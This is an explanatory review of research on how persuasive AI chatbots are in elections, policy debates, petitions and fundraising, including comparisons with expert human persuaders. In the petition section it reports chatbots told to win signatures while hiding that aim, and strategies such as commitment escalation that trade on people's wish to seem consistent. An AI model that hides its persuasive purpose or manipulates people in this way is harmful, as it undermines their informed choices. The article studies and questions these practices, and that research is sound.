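Everyone in these experiments talked with a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates, chosen at random. In the United States in 2024, the candidates were Kamala Harris and Donald Trump. The Canadian experiment, in 2025, had more than 1,500 participants, and the candidates were the Liberal leader, Mark Carney, and the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre. The Polish experiment had more than 2,100 voters and took place in the two weeks before the presidential vote of May 2025. The candidates were Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki.

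Participants rated their preference between the two candidates from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. They also said whom they would vote for if the election were held that day. The table shows the effects on this stated vote. For Canada and Poland, it covers chatbots with the standard prompt, which asked for a fact-based case.

| Election | Candidate the chatbot supported | Effect on that candidate's vote | 95% interval |
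|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Harris | 3.1 pp | 1.8 to 4.4 |
| United States | Trump | 2.2 pp | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Canada | Carney | 8.4 pp | 5.1 to 11.8 |
| Canada | Poilievre | 9.8 pp | 6.7 to 12.9 |
| Poland | Trzaskowski | 9.5 pp | 4.5 to 14.4 |
| Poland | Nawrocki | 6.3 pp | 2.2 to 10.3 |

These figures compare people who talked to one candidate's chatbot with people who talked to the rival's. They therefore combine two effects in opposite directions and are not directly comparable with the effects on policy opinions in the earlier experiments. Compared with participants' own earlier answers, the Harris chatbot raised her vote by 2.1 pp and the Trump chatbot raised his by 1.4 pp. Lin and colleagues still describe the effects on candidate preference as larger than those usually observed for video advertisements.

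The effects were smallest in the United States. The effect in Canada was almost three times as large, according to the Polish broadcaster Polskie Radio. Harris and Trump were both very well known by the autumn of 2024, so a chatbot had less to tell voters about them.

In the American experiment, the researchers also varied whether the chatbot discussed the candidates' policies or their personalities, but this made no significant difference to which candidate participants said they would vote for. The chatbots raised how likely a candidate's existing supporters said they were to vote by 2 to 3 points on a 0–100 scale. Most of this increase came from people who were not already certain to vote, since the typical participant had started at 100.

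### What happened when the researchers banned facts

Some chatbots in Canada and Poland had prompts telling them not to use facts or evidence. This reduced the effect on candidate preference by more than half in Canada, and Polskie Radio reports a similar pattern in Poland.

The results for stated votes are less consistent. The ban cut the Poilievre chatbot's effect from 9.8 to about 2.9 pp but made no significant difference for Carney or either Polish candidate. A question with only a few possible answers can miss small shifts, and the Polish sample was split between two candidates and four prompts, so a real reduction in Poland could have gone undetected.

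Another of the Polish prompts is closer to a plain prompt. It named the candidate to support and gave some details about the voter, but included almost no advice on tone or strategy. Its effect on the stated vote did not differ significantly from that of the standard, fact-based prompt. Because so few people were assigned to each prompt, this is weak evidence that the two work equally well, but it gives no sign that asking for facts helped.

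Chen and colleagues object that forbidding a model to use facts may make it worse in general. If so, the effect would be smaller partly for that reason, and attributing the whole reduction to the missing facts would overstate how much facts contribute.

The wording of the ban makes this objection stronger. Besides excluding facts, the prompt told the model not to use rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking or any strategy based on reasons, so the model was not supposed to reason about a voter's criticisms of the candidate. The prompt also left out the standard prompt's instruction to address concerns and counterarguments.

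In one sample reply that Lin and colleagues publish, the chatbot supports Carney on the economy by comparing him to a captain steering a ship through turbulent waters, and then to a skilled gardener. In another, from the American experiment with the standard prompt, a chatbot arguing for Trump names the three Supreme Court justices he appointed and connects them to the voter's interest in the courts. The second reply contains more facts, but it is also more specific and more relevant to what the voter had written.

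The GPT-5 results also suggest that, under the no-facts prompt, losing the freedom to argue mattered more than losing citations. With the plain prompt, GPT-5 cited few sources or figures and still had the largest effect in its experiment. It could also reason, answer objections and propose compromises, all of which the no-facts prompt prohibited or discouraged.

Taking facts and reasons away from a chatbot can weaken it even if asking for more facts than it would normally use brings no further gain, so the effect of the ban does not contradict the American finding about the information prompt. The two studies that added an instruction to use information do conflict. The British study covers far more issues and conversations, while the American one covers newer models. The election study is not fully independent support for the British result, because the two projects share researchers, including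 David Rand, whom Scientific American identifies as a senior author of both papers.

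## Why fact-filled replies persuade, and how models compare with expert humans

The information prompt's success in Britain suggested that language models persuade because they can deliver many relevant facts faster than a person can. Hackenburg and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2025 and predicted that models could therefore become more persuasive than even elite human persuaders. That prediction has come true in typed conversations. It is harder to establish whether the number of facts is the reason, because the experiments that varied it also changed other things.

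### Counting claims

A fact-checkable claim is a statement that someone could check as true or false. "The federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour" counts as one, while "workers deserve better" does not. The researchers had GPT-4o list the claims in every message the chatbots wrote, and it found 466,769 in about 669,000 messages. This count includes false claims as well as true ones. To check the method, two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in 198 messages, and their averaged counts had a correlation of 0.87 with GPT-4o's.

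For each of the eight persuasion strategies, the researchers then calculated the average number of claims per conversation and the average final opinion. Strategies that produced more claims also tended to persuade more, with a correlation of 0.76. The 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99, so the true correlation could be almost zero or almost perfect. The interval is wide partly because there were only eight strategies to compare. The usual formula gives an interval of about 0.1 to 0.95 for a correlation of 0.76 from eight data points.

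The slope is more precise. Each additional claim went with 0.30 pp more persuasion on the 0–100 scale (interval 0.23 to 0.38). This fits some of the study's other results better than others:

- The 500 conversations that the researchers expected to be most persuasive contained 22.1 claims on average, compared with 5.6 overall. At 0.30 pp each, the extra claims would account for about 5 of the 6.5 points by which these conversations beat the average.
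- The reward model, which picked the most promising of several draft replies, made open models 2.32 pp more persuasive but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At the same rate, those claims would account for about 0.35 pp, so most of the gain must have come from something else, such as better-chosen facts or clearer wording.

Across all conditions, the number of claims explained an estimated 44% of the variation in persuasion, and 75% among models that companies had post-trained. The researchers assigned the strategies at random, so the differences in persuasion between strategies were caused by the strategies themselves. But a prompt that asks for facts also changes other aspects of how a chatbot argues, and the correlation cannot separate the effects of those changes from the effect of the number of claims.

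### Debaters, canvassers and laypeople

If models persuade by supplying information quickly, they should be more persuasive than people who argue well but type slowly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, tested this in three experiments on British policies. Participants argued by text with either a model or a human persuader, without being told which.

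The human persuaders included 132 ordinary people and 87 who had got through a four-round online persuasion tournament. The models were more persuasive than both groups. They were also more persuasive than the experts:

| Human persuaders | Preparation and incentives | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 56 world-championship debaters | Chose their issues, researched them in advance and practised on real participants, with £1,000 bonuses on offer | 6.0 pp |
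| 43 debaters after coaching | Also practised against the AI that had beaten them, reviewed their results and saw what it would have said at key moments | 4.1 pp |
| 19 professional canvassers | Had the issues a week ahead and earned £140 an hour, plus prizes | 5.9 pp |

The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They moved opinion by 6.9 percentage points compared with a neutral chat, a little over half the models' effect. In a fourth experiment, AI also raised more money for charity than canvassers did.

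Individual talent made little difference. Persuaders within the same group typically differed by only an estimated 0.7 pp, and none was more persuasive than the AI. People's style of argument did not explain the AI's lead either. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, shared values or listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and the AI outperformed them by 6.0 pp.

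The models' lead over human persuaders shrank a great deal with time. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants gave their opinions again. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 pp, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4 pp, which is indistinguishable from zero. The models still led, but by only 1.5 pp (interval 0.5 to 2.4).

The chat rules also made it hard for human persuaders to keep up. Nobody could paste text, which kept AI-written arguments out of the human conversations but also stopped debaters from using material they had prepared. Human persuaders also could not start typing until their partner had replied. A campaign worker who sends text messages from a prepared script has neither restriction. So the models beat experts who composed every message on the spot, and the gap could be smaller for experts who can paste from a good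 file of evidence.

The models' advantage could also be smaller in speech, since people talk much faster than they type. The researchers note that rapport and personal standing may matter more face to face, although they cite studies in which video and attentive listening added little. All the human persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, so the results don't show how a model would compare with a trusted friend.

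### Slowing the model down

The most informative test limited the AI's message length and speed to roughly those of the human debaters. In the first experiment, the debaters wrote about 50 words per message and took about a minute and a half to send each one, while an unrestricted model wrote 294 words and replied in less than a second. In the second experiment, the researchers held some of the models to targets of 51 words and 92 seconds.

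The delay was easy to impose, but the models did not reliably follow instructions about length. The researchers therefore reset the requested length every day:

> new target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

A model's new target length is (E − p × M) / (1 − p), where E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already collected. The debaters averaged 51 words, so a model that has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations gets a new target of (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words. If it keeps to that target, its final average will match the debaters'. In practice, the restricted models averaged 55 words.

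The limits reduced the models' effect by 4.2 pp, leaving them level with the coached debaters, who had trailed the unrestricted models by 4.1 pp. Claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. The restricted models may still have been slightly more persuasive than debaters without coaching, who had trailed the unrestricted models by 6.0 pp, but that comparison is between two separate experiments.

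Participants' ratings fit the idea that information was what the restricted models lost. On 0–100 scales, ratings of argument strength and of how much participants had learned each fell by about 12 points, while ratings of feeling understood and of enjoyment fell by six or seven. Participants also rated the restricted models as more human-like.

This is good evidence that a model needs to reply quickly and at length to beat a coached expert, but weaker evidence about the effect of the number of claims, because the limits changed several things at once. A person who waits 92 seconds for each reply may lose interest or think of more objections. A 55-word message also has less room to explain a claim or answer what the person just said, however many facts it contains. A clearer test would vary these features separately, for example by giving one group long, immediate replies with few facts and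 another group the usual replies after a delay.

The size of the drop also suggests that additional claims become less valuable as they pile up. At the 2025 rate of 0.30 pp per claim, losing 25 claims should have cost about 7.5 pp, not 4.2. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues instead relate persuasion to the logarithm of the number of claims, so that each doubling adds the same amount. If the claims were responsible for the whole drop, each doubling would be worth

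> 4.2 / log₂(37 / 12) ≈ 2.6 pp

On this logarithmic scale, the average number of claims accounts for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across 13 human and AI conditions. The relationship also holds among the human groups alone, and claim count predicts persuasion better than word count. After adjusting for claim count, the researchers found no clear difference between AI and human persuaders. The remaining gap was about one point, and its direction depended on whether they included the restricted models.

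That adjustment has a weakness. Someone who is open to the argument may talk for longer and so hear more claims, in which case the number of claims would partly reflect how persuadable the person was.

### Why more claims might persuade

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues offer several explanations for why more claims might persuade but cannot tell which is right. Each claim may add a little to the case. A long list may also work as a cue, so that people assume a position with so much evidence behind it has merit, even if they don't examine the evidence.

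Or a chatbot that makes many claims may simply be more likely to hit on the one that matters to a particular person. Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of being the one that changes someone's mind. With n claims, the chance that at least one succeeds is

> 1 − 0.95ⁿ

The chance of success is then 46% with 12 claims and 85% with 37. Roughly tripling the number of claims less than doubles the chance of success, which fits the diminishing returns in the experiment. This would also help explain why personal information adds so little, since a chatbot that can make 37 claims doesn't have to predict as well which one will work.

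The researchers also raise the possibility that long, fast messages leave people less chance to think of counterarguments, but they point out that opinions formed with little thought usually fade faster. The AI's effect lasted at least as well as the human persuaders' did.

A rival explanation is that models sound more certain. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a ten-question quiz while a partner argued for one of two answers to each question. Human partners earned money when the quiz-taker chose the answer they promoted. Quiz-takers chose the promoted answer 67.5% of the time when the partner was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9% when it was a human. The paper's analysis of the wording suggests that Claude succeeded by expressing more conviction.

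The idea that models persuade by expressing more conviction does not fit the newer experiments on policy. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that their models used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, though also fewer hedges. Adjusting for these differences did not reduce the AI's lead. Conviction may matter more in a quiz, where a player who doesn't know the answer has little to judge by except how sure the partner seems.

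### Evidence against a simple count

Chen and colleagues found no sign that chatbots changed more minds when they cited more evidence in the American experiments on the minimum wage and tuition. Across 4,790 conversations, each extra point on their 1-to-5 rating for named sources and figures was associated with only 0.007 points more opinion change on the five-point scale (interval −0.013 to 0.026). Even at the top of the interval, the difference between the lowest and highest ratings would be about 0.1 points, while the chatbots typically moved people by around half a point.

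This analysis was exploratory, and the amount of evidence was not randomized. Chatbots may cite more sources to people who resist, which would hide a real benefit of citing sources. People also moved less in conversations where the chatbot challenged them more, probably in part because a chatbot has more to rebut when someone keeps disagreeing. The rating covers sources and numbers rather than the count of claims, so a reply with many unsourced facts could score low.

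GPT-5's drop in persuasiveness with the information prompt is harder to dismiss, because the researchers did assign the prompts at random. The prompt may have changed other things too, but the extra evidence GPT-5 cited was not enough to make it more persuasive.

Experiments on conspiracy theories separate the presence of facts from their number. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, had GPT-4 argue with Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, using several versions of its instructions. The table shows how far belief fell on a 0–100 scale:

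| Instructions | Words per conversation | Claims per conversation | Fall in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,226 | 26.2 | 10.9 points |
| Keep replies as short as possible while still persuading | 588 | 17.7 | 13.8 points |
| Persuade without evidence or reasoning | – | – | 3.8 points |

Taking the evidence and reasoning out of the replies removed most of their persuasive effect. Halving the replies' length and cutting the number of claims by a third did not detectably weaken the effect. In a second experiment, with GPT-5.2, a single tailored message had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation.

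The groups were small, with 137 people receiving the short replies, so the experiment could have missed a moderate loss of persuasive effect. After adjustment for starting beliefs, the interval for the short replies runs from 1.5 points less effect than the standard replies to 6.9 points more. If each doubling of claims added 2.6 points here too, cutting them from 26.2 to 17.7 would reduce the effect by about 1.5 points, which is barely within the interval. At the 2025 rate of 0.30 points per claim, the loss would be about 2.5 points, which is outside it. However, both rates come from opinions on policy, and beliefs about conspiracies may respond differently.

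*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that a given number of claims always has the same persuasive effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used the British information prompt word for word with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, which made about two claims per message, compared with 0.7 in the 2025 study. Participants who saw no notice about the chatbot moved 12.6 points towards its position, although a typical conversation contained only seven claims. The restricted models in the debater experiment made 12 claims and had an effect of roughly 10 points. The two effects are not strictly comparable, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose 60 issues on which people had proved persuadable and measured change from participants' own earlier answers. Still, which facts a model uses, and how well they address the person's doubts, may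 matter as much as how many it gives.

These results support a modest version of the hypothesis. A chatbot that can use evidence and argument persuades much better than one that cannot, and a steady supply of relevant facts probably gives it an advantage over a person who types slowly. Adding more facts to an argument that already has plenty may do little, and with some models it may make the argument less persuasive.

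### Why earlier studies found a draw

The AI's clear lead over experts seems to contradict a recent review. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies, with 17,422 participants. After a small correction for sample size, the average difference between AI and human persuaders was 0.02 standard deviations in the AI's favour, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09, so neither side had a detectable advantage.

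The debater experiments found a much larger gap. Opinions in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's British sample had a standard deviation of about 27 points. On that basis, a lead of 6 percentage points is roughly 0.2 standard deviations, well outside the review's interval.

Much of the disagreement comes from what the review compared. Its search ended in May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message, so the model couldn't answer objections or keep adding evidence. Almost half of the participants came from one paper that compared Claude with campaign videos. Only 1,308 people, less than 8% of the total, took part in experiments that used live conversations with human persuaders.

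Those live experiments were more favourable to AI. They were an early version of the quiz study and Salvi and others' debate experiment, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans when it had personal information about its opponent.

About 76% of the variation between the results in the review reflected real differences rather than chance, so an average near zero does not mean that AI and humans were equally persuasive in each setting. When Hölbling and colleagues analysed model, format and topic together, AI did better relative to humans in conversations than in single messages. They warn against relying on this, because 12 results are too few to estimate so many effects, and format made no significant difference when they analysed it alone.

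Debating skill is also different from the ability to change opinions. In *This House Debates AI*, Llama 3.1 405B faced 20 experienced human debaters in 100 formal debates. Five raters judged who had argued better in each debate, without knowing who had taken part. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters, but the study did not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

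## From changed opinions to signatures and donations

Almost every result so far comes from survey answers. A campaign also needs people to sign, donate and vote, and a prompt that changes their opinions may not get them to act. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots could get people to sign real petitions and donate real money. Talking to a chatbot made people much more likely to sign, but the prompts that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures.

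### Signing a real petition

The researchers ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part in both. Software assigned each person to one of eight petitions, such as the Electoral Reform Society's call for proportional representation or Compassion in World Farming's campaign for mother pigs. The system prompt instructed the chatbot to persuade the person to sign and not to reveal that aim. Conversations averaged about five turns and seven minutes. The control group talked with a chatbot about a neutral topic, such as recycling or antibiotics.

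Afterwards, the survey asked participants in both groups whether they wanted to sign. Those who did could open a signing page, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation, and click "Sign this petition". They could stop at any point, and the researchers counted only people who completed every step.

| Outcome | September 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 pp | +19.7 pp |
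| Directed charity money to the petition's organisation | +11.3 pp | +6.1 pp |
| Share of own bonus donated to the organisation | +4.9 pp | – |
| Clicks, out of 100, in a dull task that earned it money | +2.3 | – |

Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* that about 21% of people signed without persuasion and about 40% signed with it. These figures match the second experiment.

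The effects were smaller when the action cost participants money. Signing a petition and choosing which charity received money from the study were both free. When participants could give up part of a bonus, the chatbots raised the average donation by only 8p. The extra clicks were worth about 7p per person, and that effect was no longer significant without the petition on child poverty.

People are less likely to give their real name and email address just to be polite than to give a survey answer for that reason. Still, participants had just talked to a chatbot that urged them to sign, and some may have guessed that the researchers hoped they would.

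The larger effect in the second experiment could come from newer models, different petitions or better prompts. Better prompts probably don't explain all of the increase, because both experiments included the same information prompt, and its effect also rose, from about 12 to 16.2 percentage points.

### Opinions and signatures did not move together

The first experiment had 15 persuasion conditions, combining five models with three kinds of prompt. For each, the researchers estimated the effect on support for the petition and on signing it. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05. In the second experiment, across eight prompts, it was 0.18. Neither correlation differs significantly from zero.

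These correlations rest on very few data points. The usual approximation for a 95% interval, where n is the number of conditions, is

> tanh( artanh(r) ± 1.96 / √(n − 3) )

That gives −0.47 to 0.55 for the first experiment and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second, so a fairly strong positive relationship is still possible. Noise makes it harder to find one. With only about 430 people per condition in the first experiment, each signing rate could easily be off by 2 points by chance.

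The correlations also compare conditions, not individuals. They do not mean that a person's opinion has no bearing on whether that person signs.

The results for the information prompt are stronger evidence, because they come from comparing large randomly assigned groups. In the first experiment, that prompt raised support for the petition by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for a set of randomly generated prompts, but the two had almost the same effect on signing (about 12 and 13 pp). In the second, it was among the best prompts for changing opinions and the worst for signing. It raised signing by 16.2 pp, about 4 points less than the average of the other seven prompts. The standard error of that gap, estimated from the group sizes, is roughly 1.6 points.

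Participants' own reports fit this pattern. Opinions moved further in conditions where people said they had learned more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments. The correlations between reported learning and signing were −0.15 and −0.16. These figures are based on the same few conditions, but they show that the opinion measure was precise enough to reveal a strong relationship where one existed.

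All the chatbots were prompted to get a signature, so any change of opinion was a by-product. The average change in the second experiment was only 0.15 SD, less than half the effect of one overt conversation about basic income. A prompt written only to change minds might produce a different relationship between opinions and actions.

### Eight strategies for getting people to act

The prompts in the second experiment drew on research into why people act on their intentions. For each prompt, about 1,000 people talked to a chatbot that used it.

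| Strategy | What the model had to do | Effect on signing |
|---|---|---|
| Combined ("mega") | Choose freely from the seven strategies below, or use none | 23.7 pp |
| Implementation intentions | Help the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 pp |
| Commitment escalation | Lead the person from shared values to a stated intention and then a pledge | 20.6 pp |
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and outrage with vivid images | 16.2–20.6 pp |
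| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | 16.2–20.6 pp |
| Anticipated regret | Have the person imagine how they would feel if they did nothing | 16.2–20.6 pp |
| Impact efficacy | Show what one person's action achieves | 16.2–20.6 pp |
| Information about the issue | Present facts, evidence and expert findings | 16.2 pp |

The differences between the eight are unlikely to be due to chance overall (p = 0.002), but the order near the top is uncertain. The combined prompt beat implementation intentions by 2.5 points, and a difference between two groups of this size has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The 7.5-point gap between the combined prompt and the information prompt is much harder to attribute to chance.

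In the 2025 British study of opinions, a combined prompt did worse than the information prompt. The two combined prompts offered different strategies, so their results aren't directly comparable, but this is another reason not to assume that one prompt suits both changing opinions and getting signatures or donations.

Strategy mattered less for signing than for opinions. The weakest prompt's effect on signing was more than two-thirds as large as the strongest's, while effects on support for the petition ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 SD. With some prompts, many people signed even though opinions did not change significantly.

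One possible reason is that much of the effect came from the request itself. All eight prompts told the model to get a signature, and no group talked to a chatbot that simply described the petition and asked people to sign. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much the planning, the pledges or the appeals to emotion added.

The missing comparison also matters for judging manipulation. Helping someone plan an action they already favour seems harmless, but commitment escalation is more troubling because it relies partly on people's wish to appear consistent, and the chatbot hid its aim. If a plain, open request worked nearly as well, a campaign would have little reason to use such techniques.

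### Persuasion and mobilization

Political scientists distinguish persuasion, which wins people over, from mobilization, which gets people who already agree to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found signs of both in the same conversations. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the effect on signing was mainly among supporters.

This could explain why the two effects were uncorrelated. Suppose 50 people support a petition and 50 do not. One prompt moves every non-supporter from "disagree" to "neutral", but none of them signs. Another prompt changes nobody's opinion but gets 15 supporters to sign, which they had been meaning to do for months.

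Facts probably help more with the first prompt than with the second. Someone who already wants to end child poverty may need a reason to sign today rather than another statistic about it.

The analysis was exploratory, so its results deserve less confidence than the main effects on signing. The researchers checked whether opinions only looked fixed because supporters who started near the top of a seven-point scale had little room to move up, and concluded that this did not explain the pattern.

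In some experiments, such as the basic income study, the chatbot always argues against the participant's existing view. This design measures changes of mind well, but it excludes people who already agree with the chatbot's position, the group whose behaviour changed most in the petition experiments. In an election, a campaign would try to get these voters to the polls.

### A contest with professional fundraisers

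The last of the four experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested whether AI's lead over expert humans extends to raising money. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a company that had raised money for Save the Children from 2016 to 2023. They compared the canvassers with Claude Opus 4.6, using a prompt based on impact efficacy that instructed the model to explain what individual donations achieve. After a typed conversation of about ten minutes, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

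Claude increased donations about three times as much as the canvassers did. Compared with a neutral chat, the average donation from the bonus rose by 21.3p with Claude and 6.6p with the canvassers, a gap of 14.7p. In an earlier version of the paper, the increases were 17.2p and 6.4p, a gap of 10.8p (interval 6.4p to 15.1p). Claude leads by roughly the same amount in both versions, but the exact size of the lead is less certain than either figure suggests.

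In that earlier analysis, Claude persuaded 6 more people in every hundred to donate, and those who donated gave more. The extra donors can add at most 6p per person to the average, so larger gifts must account for much of the lead.

The experiment does not show that the impact-efficacy prompt was responsible. No group talked to Claude with a different persuasion prompt, and impact-efficacy was not among the top three strategies in the petition experiment. Participants also rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven single strategies, although its prompt specified only one. The largest gap, 15 points on a 0–100 scale, was for helping people plan how to act. Claude may have used several techniques without being told to, or participants who liked the conversation may have rated everything about it more highly.

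About four and a half months later, participants who returned for a follow-up survey received another £1. Having talked to Claude or a canvasser made no detectable difference to how much of it they gave. A lasting effect matters less for donations than for opinions, because the first donation had already reached the charity, while a change of opinion has to last until polling day to affect a vote.

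### Small stakes and paid attention

Both studies measured actions that required little of participants. In the fundraising experiment, participants could give at most £1, which the study had provided. AppcoUK's real campaigns for Save the Children raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36 each. A chatbot that can persuade someone to give 21p of a bonus may be unable to persuade them to give £36 of their own money.

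The first petition experiment provides a little evidence on how the effect changes with the amount at stake, because its bonuses ranged from 50p to £4. Among people with bonuses of £2 or £4, the chatbots raised donations by 12p, about 4% of the average bonus in that group. This is close to the 4.9% found across all bonus sizes, so the share did not fall sharply when more money was involved. But £4 is a small sum, and neither study included actions with serious consequences, such as voting or vaccination.

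The petitions also covered a narrow range of politics. They included nuclear disarmament, economic inequality and the right of asylum seekers to work, but no distinctly conservative cause. The effects might differ for a petition to cut taxes or immigration.

Participants also earned about £12 an hour for taking part. Simon argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. The basic income study makes a similar point about chatbots, which cannot force anyone into a political argument. Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, saying there is no evidence that AI persuasion works outside studies.

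Getting people's attention may be less of an obstacle to mobilization, since people have more reason to open a chatbot from a cause they support than from one they oppose. Neither study tested this. If it is true, the people easiest to reach would also be the most likely to act.

### Choosing a prompt by its purpose

A campaign that ranked these prompts by opinion change would put the information prompt near the top. That prompt would yield about 162 extra signatures per 1,000 conversations, compared with 237 for the combined prompt. A campaign that chose it would miss almost a third of the possible gain, although it would still collect far more signatures than with no conversation.

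Opinion change is still the better guide for a campaign trying to win over opponents before a referendum, and the information prompt may be a sensible choice if it suits the model. An election campaign would probably need one prompt for undecided voters and another for supporters who might not vote.

The same caution applies to rankings of models. Claude changed opinions on the minimum wage and tuition more than Grok did, but the petition experiments give no reason to assume that it would also persuade more people to sign. A developer that tests a new model only on people who disagree with it could therefore underestimate how well the model gets supporters to act.

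## Instructions about tone and respect

Besides telling the model which side to argue, persuasion prompts often tell it to be respectful. There is little direct evidence of how this instruction affects persuasion. None of the large experiments by Hackenburg, Chen, Lin and their colleagues changed a chatbot's courtesy while keeping the rest of the prompt the same. The available evidence comes indirectly from studies that rated the tone of finished conversations, tested prompts that changed tone along with other things, or used AI to make arguments between people more polite.

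### What "be respectful" can mean

A model with this instruction could do at least five things:

- use polite words and avoid sarcasm or insults
- acknowledge the other person's concern, for example by restating it
- ask questions and listen before arguing
- make its own case instead of rebutting each thing the person says
- admit where the evidence is uncertain or its own side has costs

Suppose a voter writes that a higher minimum wage would help her sister, who is behind on her rent. A chatbot with instructions to oppose the increase might reply:

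> That's wrong. Small shops with thin margins cut hours when the minimum wage jumps, so your sister could end up with less money. A tax credit would help her without that risk.

It could also reply:

> I'm sorry your sister is struggling with her rent, and it makes sense that you want her to earn more. I worry that small shops with thin margins cut hours when the minimum wage jumps, so she could end up with less money. A tax credit would help her without that risk. Does she work for a small business?

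Both replies are invented, and they make the same argument in almost the same words. The courteous one leaves out "That's wrong" and adds sympathy, an acknowledgement and a question. None of this gives the voter any new reason to oppose the increase.

The courteous reply still contains no statement of uncertainty. Adding that economists disagree about how often shops cut hours would change the argument itself, because the voter would have a reason to give it less weight. Listening first also changes more than the tone, since a message that only asks questions contains no arguments. An experiment that compares a "respectful" prompt with a neutral one could therefore be comparing different arguments, or different amounts of argument.

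### Ten features of 4,790 conversations

Chen and colleagues looked for habits like these in the conversations from their second experiment, without starting from a list of known strategies. They showed GPT-5 mini conversations in batches from two conditions, such as GPT-5 with each of its two prompts, told it how persuasive each condition had been, and asked what might explain the difference. They kept the explanations that came up consistently and merged similar ones, which left ten features. GPT-5.2 then rated the chatbot's side of all 4,790 conversations on each feature, from 1 (absent) to 5 (pervasive).

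The rating guide separates tone from structure. A calm, polite chatbot can still score high for argumentative framing if it keeps rebutting the user, and thanking someone for sharing a view is not enough for a top score on rapport.

For each feature, the researchers estimated how much opinion change differed between conversations rated one point apart on that feature, after adjusting for participants' characteristics. The table gives these differences in points on the five-point opinion scale. A typical conversation moved people by about half a point. The last column shows how well GPT-5.2's ratings matched those of a research assistant who reviewed 100 conversations.

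| Feature | Difference in opinion change per rating point | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Urging the person to act outside the chat | +0.379 | 0.91 |
| Rapport and affirmation | +0.121 | 0.61 |
| Framing the talk as joint problem-solving | +0.113 | 0.29 |
| Asking about the person's situation or views | +0.085 | 0.46 |
| Responding to the person's specific claims | +0.082 | 0.64 |
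| Appealing to morals and values | +0.043 | 0.56 |
| Offering alternatives or compromises | +0.026 | 0.74 |
| Named sources and numbers | +0.007 | 0.88 |
| Hedging and trade-offs | −0.117 | 0.11 |
| Argumentative framing | −0.334 | 0.51 |

At first sight, these results strongly favor courtesy. People's views shifted more when the chatbot built rapport and much less when it used argumentative framing to challenge them, with narrow intervals for both effects (0.08 to 0.16 and −0.37 to −0.30, respectively).

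The result for hedging is the least reliable, because GPT-5.2 and the research assistant barely agreed on what counted as hedging. The research assistant looked mainly for uncertain language, while GPT-5.2 gave more weight to trade-offs. They also differed on joint problem-solving, where GPT-5.2 marked chatbots down for moralising and the research assistant generally did not.

### Why gentle conversations go with larger shifts

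Chen and colleagues warn that these associations do not show cause and effect. They did not assign the tone of each conversation at random, and a chatbot has more to rebut when someone keeps disagreeing.

This alone could produce a large negative association. Suppose half of the participants are receptive. They move 1 point, and their chatbots score 2 for argumentative framing. The other half resist and do not move, and their chatbots score 4. The estimated association is

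> (0 − 1) / (4 − 2) = −0.5 points per rating point

even though the chatbot's manner had no effect on anyone.

Lin and colleagues recognised the same problem in their election experiments. They had two language models rate how far the chatbots used each of 27 persuasion strategies. They left "address objections" off the list because its use depends directly on how many objections a participant raises, and that number probably indicates how likely the participant is to change their mind.

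Requests for action, the feature with the largest positive association, probably have this problem as well. In one conversation that Chen and colleagues print, the chatbot argues against in-state tuition for undocumented immigrants. It writes "Great, glad we're on the same page!" before urging the participant to contact their representatives. A chatbot that waits for agreement before asking for action will make more such requests to people it has already persuaded.

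The associations hardly changed when the researchers compared only conversations with the same model and prompt. For argumentative framing, the figure became −0.368. The associations therefore cannot be explained by some models being both gentler and more persuasive. But they come from differences between conversations under identical instructions, where the participant's own behaviour matters most.

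Comparing whole conditions avoids much of this problem, because the researchers assigned those at random. The second experiment had eight combinations of model and prompt. Across them, the correlation between the average rating for argumentative framing and the persuasive effect was 0.14 on the yes-or-no measure and −0.20 on the five-point scale. For rapport, the correlations were 0.15 and −0.04. All four are close to zero, though with only eight data points a moderate relationship is still possible. Grok 4 with the plain prompt had the highest rapport score and the smallest persuasive effect.

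GPT-5 shows how hard it is to read tone from these scores. The information prompt, which nearly halved its persuasive effect, also changed its manner:

| GPT-5 | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Argumentative framing | 3.1 | 2.6 |
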